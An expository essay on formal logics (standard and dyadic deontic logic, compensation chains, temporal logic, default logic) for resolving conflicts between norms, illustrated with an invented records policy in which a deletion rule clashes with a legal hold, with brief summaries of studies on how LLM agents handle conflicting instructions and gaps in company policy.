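# Defeasible logic and formal argumentation for resolving conflicts between norms

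## Norms, conflicts and rules with exceptions

A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids something, or that defines what counts as something. Companies, hospitals and states issue many norms, through different departments and in different years, and some of them conflict. Two norms conflict when both apply to a case and nobody could follow both. Logicians have built several kinds of formal system for reasoning with norms. Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Defeasible logic and formal argumentation deal with defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless a sufficient counter-reason applies, and offer ways to work out which of two conflicting rules prevails.

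### The records policy

An invented company will serve as the example throughout. It keeps a record for every customer account. Its lawyers can place a record on legal hold, which means that the company has to preserve it because a lawsuit or an investigation may need it. Four clauses govern the record once the customer has closed the account:

- r1 (Records Policy 3.1, company-wide, 2024): the company must delete the record of a closed account.
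- r2 (Legal Hold Procedure 2.2, legal department, 2021): the company must not delete the record of a closed account while the record is on legal hold.
- r3 (Legal Hold Procedure 2.5): the company must delete the record once a written release has lifted the hold.
- r4 (Legal Hold Procedure 4.1): if someone deletes a held record, the company must tell counsel within 24 hours.

Suppose a customer closes her account during a dispute, and her record is on hold. Clause r1 requires deletion and r2 forbids it. No clause mentions another or says which prevails. A records clerk would probably ask the legal department. A program that clears out closed accounts overnight will either delete the record or keep it, violating a clause either way.

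### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Write O p for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not". The usual scheme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, takes obligation as basic and defines the other notions from it:

- p is permitted (P p) when ¬O ¬p, that is, when there is no duty to the contrary.
- p is forbidden (F p) when O ¬p, that is, when there is a duty to the contrary.
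- p is optional when neither O p nor O ¬p holds.

One could equally start from permission and define obligation as the absence of permission to do otherwise.

Let d stand for "the company deletes the record". For the held record, r1 yields O d and r2 yields F d, which is equivalent to O ¬d. Given O ¬d, deletion is not permitted. But an obligatory act is normally also permitted, so r1 implies that deletion is permitted. The traditional classification places every act in exactly one of three categories (obligatory, optional, forbidden). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, given the definitions above, this classification amounts to the principle that obligations never conflict, ¬(O p ∧ O ¬p). It therefore rules out the conflict in the records policy, and standard deontic logic adopts the same principle as an axiom.

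### Definitions are norms too

r1 to r4 regulate conduct that could go on without them, since people can delete files whether or not a policy exists. Searle, in *Constitutive Rules*, contrasts regulative rules of this sort with constitutive rules, which make new forms of behaviour possible. His standard example is chess: without the rules there is no such activity. His formula for a constitutive rule is "X counts as Y in context C". In the example that *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives, taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, provided that the person is not the shop's manager. Formal models accordingly tend to keep the two sorts of norm apart. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) defines a normative system as a set of constitutive norms, a set of regulative norms, and a priority relation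 that resolves conflicts between them.

The records policy depends on definitions that it does not contain. In Searle's terms, the existence of a database row with a closing date is a brute fact, while the row's status as "the record of a closed account" is an institutional fact, and some norm has to connect the two. Similarly, r3 cannot apply until somebody has settled whether a chat message from counsel saying "fine to let that one go" counts as a written release.

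A legal system can state its duties directly in terms of brute facts, or it can define legal concepts and state its duties in terms of those. Boella and van der Torre compare the two designs in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, using the example of a fenced field. The system can forbid people to enter fenced fields, or it can say that a fenced field counts as property and forbid trespass on property. The same acts are violations in both designs, but the second lets lawmakers change what counts as property without rewriting every duty that mentions it. The second design also requires more rules, and Boella and van der Torre treat the choice as a trade-off between abstraction and complexity.

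The choice also affects how one writes an exception. To open riverside fields to walkers, lawmakers can permit entry to fenced fields near a river, or they can declare that a riverside field is not property even when it has a fence. The difference also matters in the records policy if the company wants staff to be free to delete duplicate copies of held records. A permission to delete duplicates conflicts with r2, so the company has to say which of the two wins. A definition under which a duplicate does not count as a record avoids this conflict, but r1 no longer covers duplicates either, so nobody has a duty to delete them.

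### Conflict, exception, gap and breach

r1 and r2 clash as a matter of logic, because one requires exactly what the other forbids. Other conflicts depend on circumstances. A duty to delete a record by midnight and a duty to keep the server switched off until morning do not contradict each other on paper, yet nobody can fulfil both.

If one clause says that the company must delete a record and another says that it may keep it, the company can delete the record without breaking either clause. Under a narrow definition of conflict, the two clauses therefore do not conflict. Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, rejects the narrow definition, partly because under it one cannot use the tie-breaking principles of law to ask whether a permission prevails over a duty. Rejecting it seems right for company policy as well. People write permissions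 so that others can act on them, and anyone who acts on the permission to keep the record breaks the duty to delete it. In the phrase "cannot both be followed", following a norm should therefore include acting on a permission.

An exception differs from a conflict. If r1 ended with "unless the record is on legal hold", it would not apply to the held record and there would be no conflict to resolve. When both rules do apply, ranking one above the other can have the same practical effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of a lunch appointment and a choking child. Both duties are real, but the duty to take the child to hospital overrides the other, and we say that the general duty to keep appointments has an exception. Only a conflict in which neither duty overrides the other counts as a dilemma. Most readers will take r2 as an exception to r1, but the text does not state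 this. A formal system needs an explicit ranking, which defeasible logic calls the superiority relation.

Three general principles for ranking rules have long been used in law and logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes them all. Under the principle of specificity, the rule with the narrower condition wins. "Closed and on hold" is narrower than "closed", so r2 wins. Under *lex posterior*, the later rule wins, so r1, of 2024, beats r2, of 2021. Under *lex superior*, the rule from the higher source wins, which is again r1 if a company-wide policy outranks a departmental procedure. Two of the three principles would then lead the company to destroy evidence that a court may want. Nobody at the company would accept this, which suggests that the company has to decide and record the ranking itself before a logic can apply it.

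A gap is a case that the norms do not cover. For example, none of the four clauses covers an account that has been dormant for ten years but never closed. The definitions above do not allow for gaps, because they count any act as permitted if no duty forbids it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one remedy, an operator meaning "according to this normative system", which can be used to state that the system neither commands, forbids nor permits the act. A manager who later reads the records may well accept "the policy permits deletion" as a reason for having deleted a file, but not "the policy does not mention this case".

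Norms can be breached even when there is nothing wrong with them. Unlike a necessity, an obligation O p can be true while p is false, because people can break their duties. If an employee deletes the held record, r2 remains in force, and the breach does not show that it was mistaken. r4 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that takes effect because another duty has been broken. r2 forbids the deletion, and r4 prescribes what to do if it happens. The company can satisfy both by leaving the record alone, whereas in an unresolved conflict it will breach a norm whatever it does.

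Real policies mix these troubles, and outright conflict may not be the most common of them. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the written policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents act as customer-service staff for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The audit sorts the defects into five categories:

- scope gaps, where the policy is silent on a scenario
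- clauses that cover a topic but omit an edge case
- conflicting clauses
- rules that depend on a concept the policy never defines
- rules that are clear one by one but leave open whether an agent may apply them in sequence

The first two are gaps and the fourth is a missing constitutive norm. Seven of the fifty airline tasks depended on such defects, and Cao classifies none of the seven as conflicting clauses. The line between conflicts and other defects is not sharp, however. One clause bars changes to basic economy flights, another allows cabin changes on any reservation, and agents disagree on whether a customer may upgrade and then change the flight. Cao treats this as a question of sequence, but one could also read it as a prohibition conflicting with a permission. Still, a method that only ranks conflicting rules would leave much of what the audit found unresolved.

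### Why a new fact can remove a conclusion

Ordinary deduction is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a set of premises Σ entails φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ also entails φ for any set of further premises Σ′. This property suits mathematics, where proving a new theorem does not invalidate earlier ones.

Policy reasoning does not work like this. Assume that r2 beats r1 and that a written release ends the hold, and watch the answer as information comes in:

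| What is known | What follows about the record |
|---|---|
| The account is closed | The company must delete it (r1) |
| In addition, the record went on legal hold in March | The company must not delete it (r2) |
| In addition, counsel released the hold in writing in June | The company must delete it (r1 and r3) |

Each line keeps the facts of the line before, and those facts remain true, but the conclusion changes twice. Reasoning that can withdraw a conclusion in this way is non-monotonic.

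Suppose we use ordinary deduction and write r1 as "if the account is closed, the company must delete the record". Once the account is closed, the duty to delete follows, and no later fact can remove it. Adding r2 only adds the opposite duty. If we also assume that obligations never conflict, the two duties produce a contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including a duty to delete every record the company has.

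One can fix this by hand by rewriting the condition of r1 as "closed and not on hold". This works for a single exception, but the program must now prove that there is no hold before it may delete anything, whereas the original r1 allowed deletion unless a hold was found. Someone must also find and edit r1 again whenever a department creates another exception. Defeasible rules let the rule's author leave r1 unchanged and state the exception as a separate rule.

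Most non-monotonic logics are designed to keep a weaker form of monotonicity called cautious monotony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the central principles of the field. If the premises support both φ and ψ, then ψ still follows after φ is added to the premises. The records program can therefore store an intermediate conclusion, such as "this account counts as closed", and reason from it without losing its other conclusions. A reasoner can also withdraw a conclusion without any new information, after noticing a conflict between both documents it has had all along.

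Without a ranking, r1 and r2 support two extensions, or coherent sets of conclusions. The company must delete the held record in one extension and keep it in the other. A sceptical reasoner accepts only conclusions found in every extension, and so draws no conclusion about deletion. A credulous reasoner accepts conclusions found in at least one extension, and so regards either answer as defensible and leaves the choice to other considerations.

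### What AI agents do with a clash

Companies now hand this kind of work to agents built on language models, which read the policy as text. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models instructions that no reply could satisfy together, and varied only how the instructions were delivered. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When each instruction had its own message, only 23 to 63 per cent did. At most 2.92 per cent of the replies that chose a side in these two-way conflicts flagged the conflict or hedged, though the count relied on keyword patterns and may have missed some. Even when the models were told which instructions had priority, and there were only two tiers, no model followed the ranking in as many as 95 per cent of usable replies.

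These tasks were fairly arbitrary, such as which of two styles to use for field names, so there was little reason to prefer one instruction on its merits. The models were also much weaker than the strongest now available. A better model might well rank a legal hold above tidy storage. But even if its answer were correct, an auditor would not know whether it came from the content of r2 or from r2's position in the text.

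The airline tasks come closer to real policy. Cao ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task, and the agents matched the benchmark's official answer in 37 per cent of runs on the seven defective tasks, against 51 per cent on the others. The lower score alone proves little, since the official answer was only one of several defensible readings. Consistency is a better measure, and the variance between repeated runs of the same task was 1.62 times as high on the defective tasks. The benchmark's maintainers were also inconsistent. When they revised it, they set opposite answers for two tasks that fall under the same clause. The shop policy had gaps too, but they did no harm because the software tools rejected the doubtful actions. For a simple policy, a few hard-coded checks may be enough.

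Better reasoning about rules cannot prevent some failures. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) study agents that break company policy because they lack a decisive fact. An agent that cannot see whether a record is on hold will delete it under r1, however well it understands r2. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to formal rules. They start from the view that written policies inevitably contain ambiguities and gaps, and let an agent refine its reading of the policy through corrective feedback before deployment. On tasks with deliberately planted gaps, this closed up to 82 per cent of the distance to a human reference. However, the feedback has to come from someone who already knows what the policy was meant to require.

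Can an AI system resolve a conflict like the one between r1 and r2 with an answer that an outsider can check, at a cost an organisation would pay? The outsider might be an auditor, a regulator or the other side's lawyer, who has the policy and the log but no reason to trust the model. The cost includes translating the clauses into formal rules, updating those rules when the clauses change, and getting the records office and the legal department to agree on what the clauses mean.

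## Deontic paradoxes and duties that follow a breach

An outsider can check an answer only if the rules of inference behind it are explicit. The most studied set of such rules for duties is standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the benchmark system of the field. It handles two common features of company policy poorly: clauses that conflict, and clauses about what to do after a breach. Much of the later work in deontic logic consists of attempts to repair it.

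### The standard system

Standard deontic logic adds three principles about O to ordinary propositional logic:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, then its "then" part is obligatory too.
- D: O p → ¬O ¬p. If something is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then O p is a theorem as well.

The rule of necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, including "the company deletes the record or it does not". Few logicians defend this consequence on its merits. They accept it because the rule makes the system a normal modal logic, a class with well-understood mathematics.

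The semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world i has a set of acceptable worlds, in which everything obligatory at i holds. O p is true at i if p holds in every acceptable world, and P p is true if p holds in at least one. Axiom D means that every world has at least one acceptable world.

Two further principles follow from the axioms and cause most of the trouble. The first is the inheritance rule, under which O p → O q is a theorem whenever p → q is. (Necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives O p → O q.) The second is aggregation, under which O p and O q together imply O(p ∧ q).

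### Two opposite duties

Here d again means "the company deletes the record". For the held record, r1 gives O d and r2 gives O ¬d. By axiom D, O d implies ¬O ¬d, which contradicts the O ¬d from r2.

Anyone who thinks that real duties can conflict will want to drop D. But that does not help much, because the other principles still allow this derivation:

1. O d and O ¬d, as before.
2. O(d ∧ ¬d), by aggregation.
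3. (d ∧ ¬d) → q is a theorem for any q, because everything follows from a contradiction.
4. O q, by the inheritance rule.

Here q can be "the company publishes every customer's file", or its negation. One unresolved conflict about one record therefore makes every act both obligatory and forbidden. In terms of possible worlds, no world satisfies both duties, so no world is acceptable, and every statement is vacuously true in all acceptable worlds.

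Bas van Fraassen (1972) and Lou Goble (2003) explored a repair that gives up aggregation. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, sets out the truth condition behind Goble's version, which orders worlds from better to worse and allows some pairs to remain unranked. O p is true if there is some p-world such that every world at least as good is also a p-world. Suppose two worlds are at the top of the order, unranked relative to each other, and the company deletes the record in one and keeps it in the other. Then O d and O ¬d are both true, O(d ∧ ¬d) is false, and nothing follows about other customers' files.

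Without aggregation, harmless duties no longer combine either. Suppose that one clause requires the company to store held records on the server or in the vault, O(s ∨ v), and another bars them from the server, O ¬s. The natural conclusion is that the records must go in the vault, but a logic without aggregation does not license this inference, because it combines two duties. K must also be dropped, since K and the inheritance rule together yield aggregation. The records program now derives both O d and O ¬d without absurdity, but it still has no basis for choosing what to do with the file.

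### Ross's letter

The inheritance rule causes problems even without a conflict. In 1941 Alf Ross observed that a duty to post a letter would imply a duty to post it or burn it, since "I post it" implies "I post it or burn it". In the records policy, let t stand for "the company tells counsel". Once someone has deleted a held record, r4 gives O t, and the inheritance rule adds a duty to tell counsel or wipe the deletion log, which a clerk can fulfil by wiping the log.

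Defenders of the rule can answer that the clerk has still breached O t, so the extra duty excuses nobody. This answer works well if the only output is a list of breaches, but less well if a program prints a list of duties for staff to tick off, because most readers would take "tell counsel or wipe the log" as an offer of a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists Ross's paradox with several others that arise from the same rule. However, abandoning the rule altogether would also block inferences that should hold, such as from a duty to delete a record to a duty to delete the address in it.

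### Chisholm's four sentences

A contrary-to-duty obligation such as r4 causes a deeper problem, which Roderick Chisholm described in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

The records policy produces the same pattern with the addition of one instruction that hardly anyone would bother to write down, namely that staff must not report a deletion that has not happened:

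- C1: the company must not delete the held record (r2).
- C2: it ought to be that if the company does not delete the record, it does not report a deletion to counsel.
- C3: if the company deletes the record, it must tell counsel (r4).
- C4: the company deletes the record.

C1 is O ¬d and C4 is d. For each of the conditionals C2 and C3, standard deontic logic offers two renderings, with O in front of the whole conditional or only in front of its second half. None of the four combinations works:

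| C2 | C3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬d → ¬t) | d → O t | Inconsistent: C1 and C2 give O ¬t, while C3 and C4 give O t |
| ¬d → O ¬t | d → O t | C2 is redundant: it follows from C4 |
| O(¬d → ¬t) | O(d → t) | C3 is redundant: it follows from C1 |
| ¬d → O ¬t | O(d → t) | C2 and C3 are both redundant |

The redundancy matters because it makes the clauses empty. If ¬d is false, "¬d → anything" is true, so C4 alone would establish C2 whatever the company had written there. Likewise, by the inheritance rule, O ¬d implies both O(d → t) and O(d → ¬t). A company that forbids deletion would then have one rule that anyone who deletes a record must tell counsel and another that they must not. On the rendering in the third row, a company that has just destroyed evidence gets no duty to tell counsel from r4, and C1 and C2 together give it a duty not to tell them.

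The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives reasons against accepting the first row and dropping axiom D. The set still yields O t ∧ O ¬t, a dilemma that nobody finds in the original sentences, and this again makes everything obligatory. It also leads to the pragmatic oddity, in which aggregation derives O(¬d ∧ t) from O ¬d and O t, a duty to keep the record and report its deletion. The second row is consistent but has the same oddity.

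### Forrester's gentle murder

James Forrester gave a shorter derivation of the contradiction in 1984. Suppose Smith ought not to murder, but if he does, he ought to murder gently. Smith does murder, so he ought to murder gently. Murdering gently implies murdering, so by the inheritance rule he ought to murder. Given axiom D, this contradicts the first premise.

Rules of this shape are common in company policy. For example, a clause might require anyone who deletes a held record to delete it recoverably. Once the company has deleted such a record, it has a duty to delete it recoverably. Recoverable deletion implies deletion, so in standard deontic logic, it follows that the company ought to delete the record, which is the very breach whose damage the clause is meant to limit.

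### Duties relative to a condition

The most popular solution to these paradoxes treats conditional duty as basic instead of building it from O and →. Dyadic deontic logic writes O(b|a) for "it ought to be that b, given a". In the semantics that Bengt Hansson introduced in 1969 and David Lewis and Lennart Åqvist developed further, a preference ordering ranks worlds from better to worse. O(b|a) is true if b holds in all the best worlds among those where a holds. An unconditional duty O b is O(b|⊤), where ⊤ is any statement that is always true.

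For a record on hold, a sensible ranking from best to worst would be:

1. The company keeps the record and reports nothing.
2. The company keeps the record and reports a deletion by mistake.
3. The company deletes the record and tells counsel.
4. The company deletes the record and tells nobody.

The best worlds overall are those where the company keeps the record, so O(¬d|⊤) is true. Among worlds where it keeps the record, the best contain no report, so O(¬t|¬d) is true. Among worlds where it deletes the record, the best contain a report to counsel, so O(t|d) is true. All three duties hold together even when the company has deleted the record. They are also independent. Swapping the third and fourth places in the ranking removes only the duty to tell counsel, and swapping the first and second removes only the duty not to report.

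The gentle murder paradox no longer arises either. In the best worlds where Smith commits murder, he does it gently, but this does not affect which worlds are best overall, and in those he murders nobody. One can still derive that, given a murder, the best remaining worlds contain a murder, but this is trivial and does not conflict with the prohibition.

Hansson's semantics does not support factual detachment, the step from a conditional duty to an actual one once the condition holds. The company has deleted the record and O(t|d) is true, so a clerk would certainly conclude that the company must now tell counsel. But O t is short for O(t|⊤), which is false because the best worlds overall contain no report. The semantics does support deontic detachment, which goes from O ¬d and O(¬t|¬d) to O ¬t. Accepting both kinds of detachment brings Chisholm's contradiction back.

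Several philosophers hold that one may detach a duty only once its condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) built a system on this idea, with separate operators for ideal and actual duties. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, a person who has firmly decided to break a promise has an ideal duty to keep it and an actual duty to apologise. One objection, raised in the same article, is that this makes duties too easy to escape, because the person can still change her mind. The same objection applies to software. If a job will delete a held record at midnight, the duty that matters until then is to stop the job, however firmly the schedule is set. After midnight the deletion seems settled, but a copy may survive on last night's backup. The company therefore needs to define when a deletion is final, which the logic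 cannot do.

Another proposal treats the rules as defeasible and gives priority to factual detachment. In a crude version, a breach would cancel the duty it breached, much as a legal hold cancels the duty to delete. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot objected to this in the 1990s with the example of a holiday cottage that must have no fence. If putting up a fence cancels the duty not to have one, nothing shows that the owner broke a rule. This would defeat the purpose of an audit, because the log would show a deletion and a duty to tell counsel, but no breach of r2.

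### Telling an exception from a breach

Preference orderings handle breaches well but exceptions badly, while systems that reason from an explicit list of norms tend to do the reverse. In 2014, John Horty described uniting the two as an open problem, which Parent attempts to solve in a 2026 paper.

The difficulty with exceptions arises with r1 and r2. Let c stand for "the account is closed" and h for "the record is on hold", so that r1 is O(d|c) and r2 is O(¬d|c ∧ h). Suppose one of the best c-worlds were also an h-world. By r1, the company deletes the record in that world. But that world would also be one of the best worlds where both c and h hold, so by r2 the company keeps the record. The company cannot do both, so none of the best c-worlds is an h-world. O(¬h|c) follows, which means the company must not place the record of a closed account on hold. The legal department, whose job is to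 place such holds, would breach a duty each time it did so. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

Ranking "closed, not on hold, deleted" and "closed, on hold, kept" as equally good avoids this conclusion but makes r1 false, because the company keeps the record in some of the best c-worlds. Parent solves this with two orderings. One ranks worlds by how normal they are, using statements such as "records are normally not on hold". The other ranks them by how few duties they violate, and it does not count a duty as violated where a more specific duty overrides it. Parent evaluates O(b|a) by comparing the most normal worlds where a and b are true with the most normal worlds where a is true and b is false. Under these definitions, the policy keeps both r1 and r2 and does not imply a duty against legal holds.

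The paper also states when one duty overrides another. There are three conditions:

- The two duties demand incompatible things.
- The overriding duty has the narrower condition.
- It remains possible to fulfil the overridden duty when the condition of the overriding one holds.

r2 overrides r1 by this test, since deleting a held record is physically possible. The clause "if you delete a held record, delete it recoverably" does not override r2, because once someone has deleted the record, nobody can fulfil r2. It therefore counts as a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the breach of r2 stays on the books. The test is mechanical, and an auditor could rerun it.

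Parent also proves a link with input/output logic, a system that stores norms as pairs of a condition and a duty. The translation adds the negation of every overriding condition to each norm's condition. In effect, it changes r1's condition to "closed and not on hold", an edit that someone would otherwise have to make by hand after each new exception. The correspondence is exact for Hansson's best-worlds operator, but Parent proves only one direction for Goble's conflict-tolerant operator. Neither result covers the normality ordering.

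All of this relies on specificity. If two departments issue opposite duties under the same condition, neither duty is more specific, so both remain in force. Parent names a priority relation among duties as the main extension still needed, and treating permissions as exceptions is also future work. Company policy needs both extensions because it often has to settle conflicts by rank or date and contains many permissions.

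### Compensation chains

Dyadic logic ranks worlds from better to worse, but an auditor wants to know what a company did about a breach. For this purpose, Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced the compensation chain, an ordered list of duties joined by the operator ⊗. The chain a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory, and that if somebody violates a, then b becomes obligatory and fulfilling b compensates for the violation. A chain can include as many further remedies as the policy provides.

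The main inference rule builds chains from separate clauses. If one norm requires a, and another requires b on condition that a has failed, the rule merges them into a ⊗ b. For records on hold, r2 requires ¬d and r4 requires t given d, so the merged norm is:

h ⇒ ¬d ⊗ t

Governatori and Rotolo then classify each state of affairs. Leaving r1 aside for the moment, the chain gives an auditor three verdicts:

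| What the company did while the record was on hold | Governatori and Rotolo's term | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the record | Ideal | Compliant |
| Deleted it and told counsel | Sub-ideal | Breached but repaired |
| Deleted it and did not tell counsel | Non-ideal | Breached and unrepaired |

If a checker tested r2 and r4 separately instead of merging them, it would report an unrepaired breach when a company deleted the record and told counsel. The company would have fulfilled r4 but violated r2, which has no remedy attached to it. The program must also derive all the chains before it discards redundant clauses, or it may discard a clause that it needs for another chain.

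The chain also gives the result the clerk expected in Chisholm's case, because once the company has deleted the record, the only acceptable continuation is to tell counsel. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, later avoided the pragmatic oddity by allowing two duties to combine only if neither depends on a violation of the other. The duties to keep the record and to keep the server running can then form a joint duty, but the duties to keep the record and to report its deletion cannot. This restricts inference much less than giving up aggregation altogether.

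Fulfilling r4 may not repair the breach, since an email to the legal department does not bring back destroyed evidence and a court would not regard it as amends. The merging rule nevertheless treats every duty that a breach triggers as compensation for that breach. Governatori (2014) concedes in a footnote to *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that some norms have this form without legally compensating for the violation. Someone at the company therefore has to specify which follow-up duties compensate for a breach and which do not. If r4 does not, the middle row should be labelled "breached, follow-up duty fulfilled" rather than "breached but repaired".

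The mistake would have practical consequences once r1 is considered again. *Logic of Violations* recognises a genuine conflict between two duties only if the policy provides no remedy for breaching either. r2 has a remedy in r4, so the system reports no conflict between r1 and r2. If the company keeps the record, it breaches r1, which has no remedy. If it deletes the record and tells counsel, it complies with r1 and repairs its breach of r2. A program that looked for the most acceptable state would therefore delete the record and tell counsel. Governatori and Rotolo treat conflict resolution as a separate problem and leave readers free to add their own method. The example shows that adding one is essential, because r2 has to override r1 before anyone assesses compliance. They report that chains combine easily with defeasible logic, which provides a way to rank one rule above another.

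The 2006 system also has narrower limits. Its compliance verdicts cover only simple statements and their negations, so it cannot express that deleting recoverably is a way of deleting. Governatori and Rotolo do not consider this a real problem for Forrester's case, but it might be one for a company with many rules about how to do things. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) shows that a substantial fragment of the logic translates into classical modal logic, so at least in that fragment, the new operator is more a convenient notation than a new source of expressive power.

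### Deadlines and standing duties

Duties also differ in how they depend on time. A maintenance obligation requires a condition to hold the whole time the duty is in force, while an achievement obligation requires it to hold at least once in that period. r2 is a maintenance obligation, since a single deletion during the hold breaches it. r4 is an achievement obligation with a 24-hour deadline, and the company breaches it only when the deadline passes without a message to counsel.

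r1 is harder to classify. It requires deletion but gives no deadline. If one reads it as an achievement obligation with no end date, no log could ever prove a breach, and the company could satisfy both r1 and r2 by waiting for the hold to end. The conflict between the two clauses depends on reading r1 as requiring deletion at once, as the overnight program does, or at least by a date that falls within the hold. A company that added "within 30 days of the end of any legal hold" to r1 would need no logic to resolve this conflict.

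*Governing Governance* (2017) explains that temporal deontic logics usually express a deadline duty as a requirement that something happen before a given event. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) points out that, under such a duty, an act of the right type can count as compliance even if it was done before the duty came into force. If a clerk writes to counsel on Monday that the record will probably be deleted soon, and someone deletes it on Tuesday, the Monday message should not satisfy r4, and the formal rule has to exclude it explicitly.

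### Can plain temporal logic do the job?

Linear temporal logic describes a run (a sequence of states) with operators such as G p (p holds from now on) and F p (p holds now or later). Engineers already use model checkers, programs that test whether every run of a system satisfies such formulas, on industrial hardware and software. If norms were just formulas of this kind, a company could use a model checker to check its records software against its policy.

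Governatori argues that this can produce wrong verdicts. His example is an invented privacy act with three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before anyone accesses it is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

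Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. This repairs the breach of collecting personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect that information, so it had no permission to collect medical information either, and that second breach remains unrepaired. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all agreed, although he calls this only a pseudo-empirical validation.

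His formalisation represents a prohibition as "never happens" and a permission as "happens at some point". The third section includes the formula G ¬a → G ¬m, where a is collecting personal information and m is collecting medical information. It means that if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information. In the run just described, the organisation does collect personal information, so G ¬a is false and the whole conditional is true. By illegally collecting personal information, the organisation has therefore removed the ban on collecting medical information, which depended on the first ban. All the formulas of the act hold, and the checker reports compliance.

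Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. "Permitted" does not mean "will happen", and a formalisation that equates them will naturally go wrong. They write the act in the same temporal logic without this equation and obtain three formulas that sort every run into fully compliant, weakly compliant or violating. With w for a court order and b for the destruction of the information, the violating runs are those that satisfy:

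F(¬w ∧ (m ∨ (a ∧ ¬F b)))

The formula is true of a run if, at some point, there is no court order and the organisation either collects medical information or collects personal information and never destroys it. It classifies Governatori's case correctly. The same method works for r2 and r4, where the unrepaired breaches are the runs satisfying F(h ∧ d ∧ ¬F t). F t sets no time limit, so an auditor with a log that ends today could never establish that the company will not eventually tell counsel. The formula would therefore also need the 24-hour limit. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that real norms would have such limits.

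Alechina and colleagues are right about what temporal logic can express, and Governatori had already conceded that his example refutes only one formalisation and that others may succeed. His remaining objection is that a person has to work out which norms hold, and when, before writing the correct formulas, so the tool only confirms reasoning done elsewhere. The reply partly supports this objection, because its formulas contain no permissions. Alechina and colleagues worked out for themselves that only a court order permits the collection of personal information, and wrote the court order directly into the condition on medical information. If an amendment let customers consent to the collection of their personal information, someone would have to find and rewrite every formula that relied on that conclusion. This may be acceptable for a short, stable policy, and the company gets mature tools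 in return.

Governatori traces the paradox to a cause that also affects standard deontic logic. A repaired breach leaves the company in a state that is still legal in a weak sense. Suppose a logic counts an act as permitted whenever it occurs in at least one legal state. Deleting a held record is then permitted, because it occurs in the state where the company deletes the record and tells counsel. If a further clause lets technicians shred a disk whenever deletion of the records on it is permitted, a program using this logic would approve the shredding, which would remove the last chance of recovering the evidence. Governatori conjectures that every logic that defines permission this way has a version of the problem. A system can avoid it by treating an act as permitted only when a rule in the policy permits it.

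## Default logic with priorities

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, is one way to express that r2 overrides r1. It uses classical logic for the facts and adds rules that apply unless something contradicts them.

### Defaults and extensions

A default has the form α : β / γ, where α is the prerequisite, β the justification and γ the conclusion. If one has derived α, and nothing one can derive contradicts β, one may conclude γ. In a normal default the justification and the conclusion are the same. With c, h and d again standing for the closed account, the hold and the deletion, the two conflicting clauses become normal defaults:

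- r1: c : d / d
- r2: c ∧ h : ¬d / ¬d

A default theory consists of a set D of defaults and a set W of facts. For the held record, W = {c, h}.

Whether a default applies depends on what else one can derive, and that depends in turn on which defaults apply. Reiter's definition of an extension copes with this circularity by guessing and checking. Rintanen (2011), in *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics*, restates it in a form that one can follow step by step:

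1. Guess a set of conclusions E.
2. Start from the facts in W.
3. At each step, add whatever follows logically, plus the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is already there and whose justification E does not contradict.
4. E is an extension if this construction yields exactly E.

The held record allows four guesses about deletion:

| Guess E | Defaults that apply | Result of the construction | Extension? |
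|---|---|---|---|
| c, h, d | r1 | c, h, d | Yes |
| c, h, ¬d | r2 | c, h, ¬d | Yes |
| c, h | r1 and r2 | c, h, d, ¬d | No |
| c, h, d, ¬d | neither | c, h | No |

The third row shows that every extension answers the question, so a reasoner who wants to suspend judgement can do so only by comparing extensions.

A theory with only normal defaults always has at least one extension, but other theories may have none. Suppose someone encodes an instruction to put every unheld record on hold as c : ¬h / h. For a record without a hold, applying the default contradicts its own justification, and not applying it leaves it applicable. The theory therefore has no extension, and the logic yields no answer to any question.

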